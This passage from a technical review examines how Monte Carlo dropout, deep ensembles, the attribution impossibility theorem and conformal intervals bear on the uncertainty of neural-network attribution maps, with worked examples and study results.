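At the input (1, 1), the hidden units have values 1 and 2, and the output is 3. Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 2, because $x_1$ acts through both units, and gives $x_2$ a score of 1.

Now let dropout keep each hidden unit with probability 0.5 and double the units it keeps, so that the average output stays the same. There are four equally likely sub-networks:

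| Units kept | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| only $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| only $h_2$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean scores are 2 and 1, the same as without dropout. The variances are 2 and 1, so the standard deviations are about 1.41 and 1. The covariance is 1, and the four entries of the covariance matrix add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is the variance of the output.

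If dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.9 instead and divides the kept units by 0.9, the means are still 2 and 1, but the standard deviations fall to 0.47 and 0.33. In general, for a keep probability $q$, they are

$$\sqrt{2(1-q)/q} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{(1-q)/q}.$$

These formulas include no term for the training data. Changing the keep probability from one setting to the other changes the apparent uncertainty of the explanation by a factor of three, even though the weights stay the same. The score of $x_1$ still varies less relative to its mean than the score of $x_2$ at every keep probability, because $x_1$ has two routes to the output and dropout rarely cuts both.

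The spread also depends on the network's width. If we replace $h_2$ with two identical copies that each contribute half as much, the network still computes the same function with dropout off. But with a keep probability of 0.5, the standard deviation of $x_2$'s score falls from 1 to 0.71, because dropout now has to remove both copies to bring the score to zero.

People often choose the dropout rate for accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a grid search found the highest accuracy at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and the final model used 12.5%. In the small network above, raising the rate from 8% to 18% would increase every standard deviation by about 60%. Good rates also differ between tasks. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 10% worked best on CIFAR-10 but worked badly for a larger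 network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, where the experiments used 5%.

If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with ten dropout samples and 10% with fifty. More samples make the estimate more precise for the chosen dropout rate, but they don't help us judge whether that rate was appropriate.

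### Early use on images of polyps

Polyps are growths in the colon that can turn into cancer, and doctors miss some of them during screening. In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018) trained two networks, improved versions of FCN-8 and SegNet, to label each pixel of a colonoscopy image as polyp or background. Both began with the layers of VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. The dataset had 912 images from 36 patients, and no patient was used for both training and testing.

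For each test image, the 2018 study ran ten dropout samples and mapped the standard deviation of the prediction at every pixel. It computed a guided-backpropagation map in a separate step, so it measured the uncertainty of the prediction but not of the explanation.

The maps were still informative. When both networks found the polyp, the predictions varied only around its border, which even doctors cannot locate exactly. In another image, SegNet marked a second, nonexistent polyp on a ridge of the colon where the predictions varied widely. The attribution maps highlighted the edges of polyps and, for SegNet, also ridges of the colon.

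The same group (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen) combined the two techniques in a longer study, *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (2020). They ran guided backpropagation through ten dropout samples of FCN-8, at a dropout rate of 0.5, and computed the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient. They called this *Monte Carlo guided backpropagation*. They coloured a pixel green if it was important and its importance varied little, and red if it might be important but its importance varied a lot.

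In two of the three examples discussed in detail, the network outlined the polyp correctly, and the ordinary attribution map highlighted both the polyp and an area near the left edge of the image. The polyp came out green and the area on the left red. In the third, the network missed the polyp and marked a large part of the colon instead, and no region came out as reliably important.

This is the hoped-for result, but the group judged the attribution uncertainty only by eye. They tested the prediction uncertainty numerically and found that precision fell as they included more uncertain pixels. A comparable test for the maps would delete the green and the red pixels in turn and check whether deleting the green ones changes the output more. Without such a test, a doctor has little reason to ignore the red areas. In the worked example, $x_2$ has a score of zero in half of the sub-networks but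 contributes to the output of the full network, which is the one normally used.

Guided backpropagation is also a weak choice for this purpose. Its pictures barely change when the network's weights are randomised, so they may also change little under dropout, regardless of what the network relies on.

Many applied studies still use attribution and dropout sampling separately. *DWFAU-Net*, for example, presents a single GradCAM heatmap and uses its 20 dropout passes only to measure the uncertainty of the prediction.

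### What all the samples share

Dropout changes only the layers that contain it. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, which combine the patterns into a classification. Its designers placed dropout only after the first two fully connected layers. Wickstrøm and colleagues kept this placement in FCN-8, where the corresponding layers belong to the first stage after the encoder. The thirteen convolutional layers were therefore the same in all ten samples that they drew.

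We can see what this does to the maps by writing $\phi(x)$ for the output of the fixed layers and $g_t$ for the rest of sub-network $t$. The chain rule gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_x f_t = J_\phi(x)^\top\, \nabla_\phi g_t,$$

where $J_\phi(x)$ contains the derivatives of the fixed layers' output with respect to the pixels. Only the second factor varies between samples. Every map is a different weighting of the same visual patterns, and the spread does not reflect the possibility that retraining would have produced other patterns. Guided backpropagation changes the formula but still sends every signal back through the same fixed layers.

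*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* derives its result for networks with dropout before every layer of weights, and *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) extends it to the filters in convolutional layers. But dropout in convolutional layers may not add much variation. Labach and colleagues explain that neighbouring values in these layers are highly correlated, so dropping some at random has little effect on training. The same redundancy would make attribution maps look stable. One remedy is spatial dropout, which removes all of a filter's output at once.

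Even with dropout in every layer, the samples all come from one trained network. In the earlier example of two interchangeable features, some training runs learn the weights (1, 0) and others learn (0, 1). If a network has learned to ignore the second feature, every connection from that feature has a weight of zero. Dropout multiplies weights by zero or by a constant, so these weights stay at zero in every sample. The second feature's score therefore has a standard deviation of 0, although another training run could have given that feature all the credit.

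According to the July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the family of approximations that includes dropout usually stays close to one good solution, and so underestimates the uncertainty that comes from very different solutions that fit the data equally well.

### How well does dropout approximate a Bayesian model?

Reading dropout's spread as epistemic uncertainty assumes that the sub-networks approximate a Bayesian *posterior*, the probability distribution over weight settings given the data. A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, and its predictions should vary more where data are missing, but critics argue that dropout does not reliably do either.

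Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights. Copying every example equally often doesn't change that average, so the best weights stay the same, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. A Bayesian model that treated the copies as new observations would become more certain. Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", but it also applies to explanations, because identical sub-networks produce identical attribution maps and therefore the same spread between them.

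Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out a case that includes training. Their network adds up $K$ units with equal weights and has a dropout rate of $p$. It learns to predict a set of numbers with average $\bar y$. After training, the variance of its output is

$$\frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(K - Kp + p)^2}.$$

In the formula, the variance depends on the dropout rate and the number of units, and it grows with the square of the value to predict. It does not depend on the amount of data or its scatter. A test used 500 units and two datasets that both averaged 10, one with much more scatter than the other. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives 0.050, and the measured variances were 0.058 and 0.076. At 0.5, it gives 0.199, and the measured variances were 0.214 and 0.249. The noisier data raised the measured variance somewhat, but the dropout rate had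 a far larger effect. Small nonlinear networks behaved similarly.

The main reply is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agree that a fixed rate gives poorly calibrated uncertainty and that the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. Their method learns the rate during training. It replaces the all-or-nothing choice to keep or drop each unit with a number between 0 and 1, which lets gradient descent adjust the rate, and adds a term to the training objective that pushes the rate towards 0.5. That term has less influence as the dataset grows. In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also decreased.

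Learning the dropout rate answers the objection about copied data, since the rate would now change. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference. It also doesn't help the many studies that set the rate to 0.5 by convention.

The Bayesian argument also has a technical problem. It treats training as minimising how far the dropout distribution is from the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite because dropout places all its probability on isolated weight settings, while the posterior spreads it over a continuous range. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) conclude that the objective is therefore ill-defined. They propose a modified divergence that remains finite, and show that earlier attempts to justify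 dropout lead to it as a limiting case.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, are more critical of the Bayesian interpretation. They fitted a model with ten weights for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout allows only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of that model, and none was the true one, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. This is a harsh test, since a deep ensemble also has a finite number of networks and would fail it too. Their other argument matters more for attributions. They show that the peaks of the dropout distribution are always the trained weights with some set to zero, wherever the peaks of the true posterior lie. The original work described the distribution as having many separate peaks, which makes them sound more like different solutions than they are.

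Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran the latest direct test in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, training each on a wavy curve with a gap in the middle of the data. Uncertainty from both Bayesian methods rose inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's variance stayed nearly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, dropout made large errors in the region without data, but its uncertainty estimates were no higher there. When they pooled dropout networks trained from different random starts, the uncertainty rose in the gap because the networks' predictions differed there.

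In the 2015 paper's example, by contrast, dropout networks became visibly less certain when they extrapolated measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Those networks were much larger, with four or five layers of 1,024 units compared with two layers of 32. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method.

Ramos and Hortua (2024), in *Deep Bayesian segmentation for colon polyps*, write that dropout sampling of the kind Wickstrøm and colleagues used often gives inaccurate uncertainty estimates, and they use other Bayesian methods for the same task. Their criticism, like the rest of this debate, concerns predictions. But attribution maps come from the same sub-networks, so a spread that fails to widen for unfamiliar inputs is a poor basis for a warning about their explanations. It is safer to read a dropout spread only as a measure of how much the scores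 depend on particular units of one trained network.

### Calculating the spread without sampling

If small changes to the weights cause roughly proportional changes in the attribution map, we can calculate the spread directly. Chiaburu and colleagues compare this approach with sampling. Let $J$ be the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which feature $i$'s score changes with weight $j$. If we add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight, the covariance matrix of the scores is approximately

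$$C \approx \sigma^2 J J^\top.$$

The same formula handles noise in the input when $J$ contains the rates of change with respect to the input features. To find the rates in $J$, Chiaburu and colleagues change one weight or feature by a tiny amount, recompute the map, and divide the change in the map by that amount.

In the worked example, let the two hidden units have output weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, both equal to 1. The scores at (1, 1) are $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_2$, so

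$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma^2 J J^\top = \sigma^2 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is the covariance matrix that dropout produced at a keep probability of 0.5. The two match exactly because the scores depend linearly on the output weights.

Chiaburu and colleagues used normally distributed noise instead of dropout, with standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5. They tested five explainers on a small network that predicts the fuel consumption of cars and another that recognises handwritten digits, with ten random inputs from each dataset. Two of the explainers were occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how much the output changes, and saliency, which uses the size of the raw gradient. The table compares the calculated variance with the sampled variance.

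| Explainer | Noise in the car data | Noise in the digit images | Noise in the final layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | agree | agree | agree |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | agree | disagree at low noise | agree |
| Saliency, guided backpropagation | both zero at low noise | disagree at low noise | agree |

The agreement in the last column is expected, because the formula is exact when scores are linear in the final layer's weights, as they were in the worked example. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give such scores when they explain a network's raw output, which is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. Noise in earlier layers would have been a harder test of the formula.

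The zeros arise because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, so a small change in the input leaves the saliency map unchanged. For example, the gradient of the small network is (2, 1) at the input (1, 1) and at all nearby inputs. The two estimates agree, but a variance of zero only means that the noise was too small to reach the next piece.

On the digit images, the calculated variance kept falling as the noise became smaller, while the sampled variance levelled off. Chiaburu and colleagues trace this to the ReLU units, because the plateau disappeared when they removed the ReLU activation. The small network suggests how this could happen. At the input (0, 1), $h_1$ is exactly at the corner of its ReLU. Any noise in $x_1$, however small, switches the unit on about half the time, so the gradient for $x_1$ jumps between 1 and 2, with a standard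 deviation of 0.5 at every noise level. Digit images have large areas of pure black, which could leave many units close to such a corner. In these cases the sampled variance is more reliable, because the formula assumes smooth changes but the map changes in jumps.

In most other cases, the choice between the two methods depends on how much computation each needs. Once $J$ is known, the formula gives the variance for any noise level without new maps, whereas sampling has to be repeated for each level. But finding $J$ by this method takes one new map for every weight or input feature, which meant 64 maps for the final layer of the car network and 640 for that of the digit network. VGG16 has about 138 million weights, so covering them all would take about 138 million maps, compared with the ten that Wickstrøm and colleagues drew with dropout.

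## What does disagreement between ensemble members show?

Dropout samples are variations on one trained network, but the members of a deep ensemble are trained separately, so one member may rely on features that another does not use. Each member gives only one attribution map for a given input, and every additional map requires training another network, so ensembles often have only about ten members.

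### Why retrained networks differ more than dropout samples

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures error on the training data. Many separate regions of the space of possible weights, called basins, have a low loss. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), ensemble members reliably end up in different basins.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether networks trained from different random starts behave differently. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from several starts, then sampled around each trained network with Monte Carlo dropout and three other methods. The weights of separately trained networks were almost unrelated, but reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing what it computes, so they also compared predictions. They divided the share of images to which two networks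 gave different labels by the sampled network's error rate, since inaccurate networks disagree more often through random mistakes. At similar accuracy, separately trained networks differed more from each other than dropout samples did from the network they came from. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

Fort and colleagues did not compute attributions, but if each network's scores add up to its output, networks that predict differently must also have different maps. Networks with different maps can still make the same prediction, as the example of the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) showed. An ensemble's spread is also not necessarily larger than that of Monte Carlo dropout, because a high dropout rate can produce a large spread too.

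Members of an ensemble usually differ in more than their initial weights. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports on pools of 100 networks, where each pool varied only the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or the units that dropout removed during training. It uses four attribution methods to compare pairs of networks that predicted the same class. Changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap among the top-ranked features on tabular data, but on images it mattered less which of the three varied.

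The members of an ordinary ensemble all share one model design. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models with identical predictions across 24 datasets. Their attributions agreed strongly within one class, such as tree-based models, but much less between classes, such as trees and linear models. Ten networks of the same design can therefore produce similar attribution maps even when another kind of model would produce a different one.

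The spread can also include noise from the explainer. Hwang and colleagues separated this noise from the effect of retraining by first retraining the model with SHAP's random seed fixed, and then rerunning SHAP with new seeds on a fixed model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, while SHAP's sampling caused more on two large ones. Running the explainer several times on one ensemble member helps check for this noise before treating the spread as disagreement between networks.

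### Filtering out disagreement in clinical time series

Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen ran guided backpropagation through dropout samples on images of polyps, and soon afterwards applied ensembles to medical measurements over time. For the second study, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) trained ten convolutional networks per task and explained them with *class activation maps*.

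These maps need a particular kind of network. Its last convolutional layer contains $K$ filters, and filter $k$ has an activation $z_{k,t}$ at each time step $t$. The network adds up each filter's activations over time and combines the totals with weights $w_k$ to get the class score. We can therefore split the class score into one contribution per time step:

$$r_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_{k,t}\Bigr).$$

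The maximum removes negative contributions, which Wickstrøm and colleagues considered hard to interpret. They rescaled each network's scores to run from 0 to 1, then computed the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ across the ten networks. Finally, they set the mean score to zero wherever the networks disagreed too much:

$$\tilde\mu_t = \begin{cases} \mu_t & \text{if } \sigma_t < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \epsilon = \text{the average of } \sigma_t \text{ over all time steps.}$$

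Suppose a series has five time steps with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The average is 0.12, so the filter removes only the third step. If every standard deviation were ten times smaller, the filter would still remove that step, even though the networks would agree closely about it. The filter finds the steps where the networks disagree most within one series, but it doesn't show whether they agree well overall. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that users can choose a different threshold.

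For a numerical test, they generated noisy waves of 250 time steps, each with an upward or downward spike, and trained networks to tell the two kinds apart. They counted nine steps in and around the spike as relevant. They also measured consistency, the share of top-ranked steps that two models trained from different starts have in common. For this they used the synthetic data and ECG200, a public set of single heartbeats, some from patients with a heart attack.

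| Test | One network | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant steps found among the top 9 | 0.703 | 0.736 |
| Relevant steps found among the top 15 | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| Consistency of the top 5, synthetic data | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Consistency of the top 5, heartbeats | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Consistency improved far more than accuracy, as we would expect from averaging alone. Averaging ten independent maps reduces their random variation by a factor of about three, but it can't correct an error that all ten share. The accuracy test measures whether the maps find the spike, which is not quite the same as faithfulness, because a network could recognise a spike from only a few of its nine steps.

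The evidence for the filter itself consists of examples. In one heart attack, the average map highlighted three parts of the heartbeat, but the filter kept only a steep early rise that doctors associate with heart attacks. Another example used C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that normally rises after surgery and then falls, but often rises again if the patient gets an infection. For one infected patient, the filter kept only a rise around days 12 and 13 and removed a plateau and the end of the series, where the networks disagreed. Both results are medically plausible, but nobody tested whether the steps the filter removed mattered less to the networks' predictions.

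### How far do equally accurate networks disagree?

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for any binary classifier, there is another that gives the same label to every input but has almost arbitrary gradients. To construct it, they take an unrelated bounded function and shift it up until it is positive wherever the original classifier's label is positive, and down until it is negative wherever the label is negative. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new classifier has the labels of the old one and the gradients of the unrelated function, except in a thin strip along the decision boundary, where the function is adjusted to keep it continuous.

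For example, suppose a classifier calls a flat expensive if it has more than 50 m². Its score could be a function of the distance to the station, with values between −1 and 1, plus 2 for large flats and minus 2 for small ones. The label is the sign of the score, so it depends only on area, but away from the boundary only distance has a non-zero gradient. Integrated gradients would do better if the baseline were a small flat at the same distance from the station as the large flat being explained, because the path would cross the boundary and all the credit would go to area.

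The theorem shows that such classifiers exist but not that training produces them, so Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets. They computed gradient maps for randomly chosen networks and measured the overlap between the maps' top five features. The baseline was the overlap between maps of *different* inputs in the *same* network. The table gives the results for tabular data when only the random seed changed.

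| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different networks |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 |

On German Credit, an overlap of 0.27 means that two networks shared just over one of their top five features. Two random sets of five from the 61 input columns would share about 0.4 features on average. Two networks explaining the same applicant agreed only slightly more than one network explaining two different applicants. On the seizure data, two networks explaining the same input agreed slightly less than one network explaining two different inputs.

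German Credit is an extreme case. It has only about 700 training examples, and at least two networks disagreed about the label for 57% of the test applicants, compared with 4% to 10% of inputs on the other datasets, so some of the maps probably explained opposite decisions. The 61 columns also come from only 20 original attributes, because each category has its own column, so two networks could rely on the same attribute through different columns without this counting as overlap. But even removing a single training example, without changing the seed, lowered the overlap to 0.49.

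Averaging the maps over an ensemble made them more similar from one ensemble to the next, and the similarity grew with the number of members, from five to 20. On their main measures, ensembling doubled the agreement on average. A simple model predicts an increase of this kind. If each map is a common pattern plus independent noise, and two single maps have a correlation of $r$, then two averages over $n$ maps have a correlation of

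$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For German Credit, $r$ was 0.28, which gives 0.66 with five networks and 0.85 with fifteen. Adding networks does not reduce the disagreement between members. Two ensembles can produce nearly identical average maps even when hardly any two networks within them agree.

A *selective ensemble* also abstains when the lead of the most popular label over the second could be due to chance. At the usual 5% significance level, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. With ten networks and two labels, at least nine must agree. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of German Credit applicants and on 3% to 6% of inputs in the other datasets. Whenever two ensembles both labelled an input, they gave it the same label. Abstaining also made the average maps more consistent, most noticeably on German Credit. But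 the test uses only the labels, so an input passes even if all ten networks reach the same label for different reasons.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

When two features carry the same information, more careful training cannot make every good model rank them in the same order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem and check the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. It concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

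- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.)

According to the theorem, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two good models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose one model gives floor area a higher score than the number of rooms, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say area. A stable ranking must then put area first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second model's scores. Putting the number of rooms first would make it unfaithful to the first model's scores in the same way.

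The proof is short because it assumes that good models can give opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that this happens when two correlated features are interchangeable. If a good model scores one feature higher, swapping its two inputs gives a new model with those scores reversed. The new model is just as accurate because swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If training doesn't favour either feature, each order comes up half the time.

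Strong correlation alone is not enough. In a dataset on breast cancer, the two features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but one matters clearly more, and their order flipped in only 2%. A set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club had three correlated pairs and no unstable ones. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, the share of models with the less common order is roughly

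$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For equal features this gives 50%, and for a gap of two standard deviations about 2%.

#### The survey of 77 datasets

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this definition 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

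A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so the survey does not show that 68% of rankings are mostly unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models will miss many pairs whose true rate is close to 10%. But chance can also inflate the figure. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, so a dataset with many such pairs is likely to count as unstable even if no pair has a true rate of 10%.

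#### Averaging 25 models

Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of separately trained models and report ties for features that the average can't separate. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. With 25 models, correlated features changed order less than 1% of the time in one synthetic test. In another, the rate fell from 16–19% for single models to 3–4%.

The hardest pair in the breast cancer data improved much less. Its order flipped in 44.8% of comparisons with one model, 45.2% with ten and 29.8% with 25. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average probably used the same ones. A formula in the same paper suggests about 120 models for this pair:

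$$M = 2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2, \qquad \text{with } \Delta/\sigma \approx 0.15.$$

The number of models needed to settle the order of two features grows without limit as the gap in their importance shrinks. If the features are equally important, averaging over more models never settles the order, because the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero but its sign remains a matter of chance. The correct result is then a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models first and testing whether the average gap is significantly different from zero.

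Requiring unanimity can also produce ties. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes keeping only the comparisons on which all good models agree. These comparisons are always consistent with one another, whereas majority votes can form a cycle. If three models rank features as ABC, BCA and CAB, most put A above B, B above C, and C above A. However, requiring unanimity means that a comparison can be lost if just one model out of 1,000 differs. For neural networks, the set of all good models may also be too large to search, and an ensemble of ten is only a small sample of it.

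#### Global rankings and single predictions

The theorem applies to any attribution scores that meet its assumption, but most of the experiments use SHAP on tree models and concern *global* rankings, which order features by the average size of their scores over many inputs. Rankings for single inputs can be more stable than global ones, although Caraker and colleagues argue that they must be at least as unstable on average. Single-input scores do vary at least as much, but their order also depends on the gap between them, and averaging can remove a gap. Suppose area matters most for half the flats and distance for the other half, and all models agree about every flat. The two global averages will be nearly equal and may easily change order, although each flat's own ranking is stable.

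They do examine single predictions in one simulation, where they trained 25 models on 10,000 artificial loan applications with five correlated income features. For 43.2% of the refused applicants, the main reason given depended on which model produced the explanation.

Neural networks were less stable than trees in the one direct comparison. Across 20 small networks trained on the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of cases, compared with 37% for XGBoost. The networks were explained with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, so Caraker and colleagues also ran it 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable across those runs, so most of the disagreement came from retraining. Their other experiments with neural networks used text, not images.

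### Conformal explanation intervals

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, try to estimate the explanation of the *true model*, the one that describes how the data arose. They give a range for each score instead of a ranking. Each range should contain the true model's score with, say, 95% probability.

One of their methods considers every model whose training loss is close enough to the minimum that it could plausibly be the true one, and searches these for the lowest and highest attributions. This needs no assumption about which models are likely, but the intervals are very wide. *Conformal explanation intervals* are narrower. They rely on a prior, a probability distribution over possible true models, and work by simulation:

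1. Train a model on the real data and compute its explanation.
2. Draw a model from the prior and pretend that it is the true one. Use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a new model on those labels, and measure how far its explanation is from that of the pretend true model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times, and sort the distances.
5. Take the 96th smallest distance, and include every explanation within that distance of the one from step 1.

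If the true model is also a draw from the prior, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks in the combined order. The probability that it is among the 96 smallest is therefore 96/101, or just over 95%.

The guarantee therefore holds on average over the prior. If many true models were drawn from the prior, and each produced its own dataset, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true model's explanation. This is weaker than a 95% probability given the dataset we have. The guarantee also concerns the true model's explanation, not the trained network's, which is already known and lies at the centre of the interval.

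Marx and colleagues tested their methods on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They included a Bayesian method, which samples from the exact posterior, and a naive method, which refits the model 100 times and uses the spread of the explanations. Sampling from the exact posterior is possible for linear models but rarely for neural networks. The target coverage was 95%.

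| Method | Intervals containing the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| All plausible models | 100% | 3.93 |

Naive refitting is the closest of the four to an ordinary ensemble, and its intervals were about a quarter as wide as they needed to be. In one example, the outcome depended only on the first of the two correlated features, but the refitted models consistently gave that feature too little importance, so they agreed with each other despite being wrong. A deep ensemble can have a similar problem because its members usually all train on the same data, and any chance pattern in that data affects them all.

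The Bayesian method's main weakness for neural networks is its prior. When Marx and colleagues centred the prior for linear models on the wrong values, the method's coverage fell to 75%, while the conformal intervals still covered 99%. That tested only one kind of wrong prior. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, the prior was either a normal distribution over every weight or a distribution centred on a partly trained network. The intervals narrowed as the training set grew, and were negligibly wide at 10,000 images. Nobody can check their coverage, because the true model is unknown. On real tabular data, the method identified displacement, horsepower and weight as important for a car's fuel consumption, but it couldn't separate the features in a protein dataset.

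### Explaining one network or a family of networks

Marx and colleagues distinguish two uses of explanations. In *model auditing*, we want to know how a particular model works, as when the engineer in the rent example debugs the one network in use. In *scientific inquiry*, we want to learn about the world, for example what determines rents. Disagreement between ensemble members means different things in the two cases.

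For scientific inquiry, disagreement between ensemble members is direct evidence that the data do not determine which explanation is right for the task. Agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because all the networks may have learned from the same unrepresentative data.

To audit a deployed network's map, we have to test that network itself, for instance with a deletion test. Disagreement with the other networks' maps does not show that the map is unfaithful, because faithful maps of different networks also differ.

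A bank that retrains its model every month may give two similar applicants different reasons for a refusal, each faithful to the model in use at the time. The bank should know about this instability, but replacing each reason with an average over 25 models can misinform applicants. Caraker and colleagues stress that averaging changes only the explanation, not the deployed model. If that model refused someone because of a low salary while most of the others would have relied on a low bonus, the averaged explanation will be stable but will give the applicant the wrong reason.

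## How can many attribution maps be summarised and shown?

A hundred dropout runs produce a hundred heatmaps of the same image, too many for a doctor to compare by eye, so researchers reduce them to one or two pictures, usually by taking a mean, a measure of spread or a percentile at each pixel. Two of these summaries can rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

### The mean map

We saw earlier that, for gradient times input and integrated gradients, the mean map is also the map of the average output. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) give a general condition for this. Write $A[f]$ for the map that an attribution method gives for a function $f$ at a fixed input. The method is *linear* if the map of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. If the network's weights also affect the map only through $f$, then

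$$A\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} f_t\Bigr] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} A[f_t].$$

The right-hand side is the average of the maps, and the left-hand side is the map of the average output.

They prove the equation for integrated gradients, plain gradients and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in ReLU networks. The only exceptions are rare inputs that fall exactly on the corner of a ReLU unit, where the gradient is undefined. The result also saves memory, because a program can compute the separate maps one at a time. Explaining the average output directly would require holding every sampled network in memory at once.

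Guided backpropagation and saliency maps don't meet the condition. Saliency maps fail because they take the absolute value of the gradient, which is not a linear operation. For example, if one network computes $x$ and another computes $-x$, their average is zero everywhere, so its gradient is zero, but the average of the two absolute gradients is 1. Other LRP rules satisfy the equation only approximately.

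Rescaling causes a similar problem. Suppose two networks give the maps (4, 2) and (1, 0). Their mean is (2.5, 1), so the second feature has 40% of the first one's score. If we first rescale each map so that its largest score is 1, the mean becomes (1, 0.25) and the second feature has only 25% of the first one's score. Wickstrøm and colleagues removed negative scores and rescaled each map before averaging, so their average maps for clinical time series have this problem.

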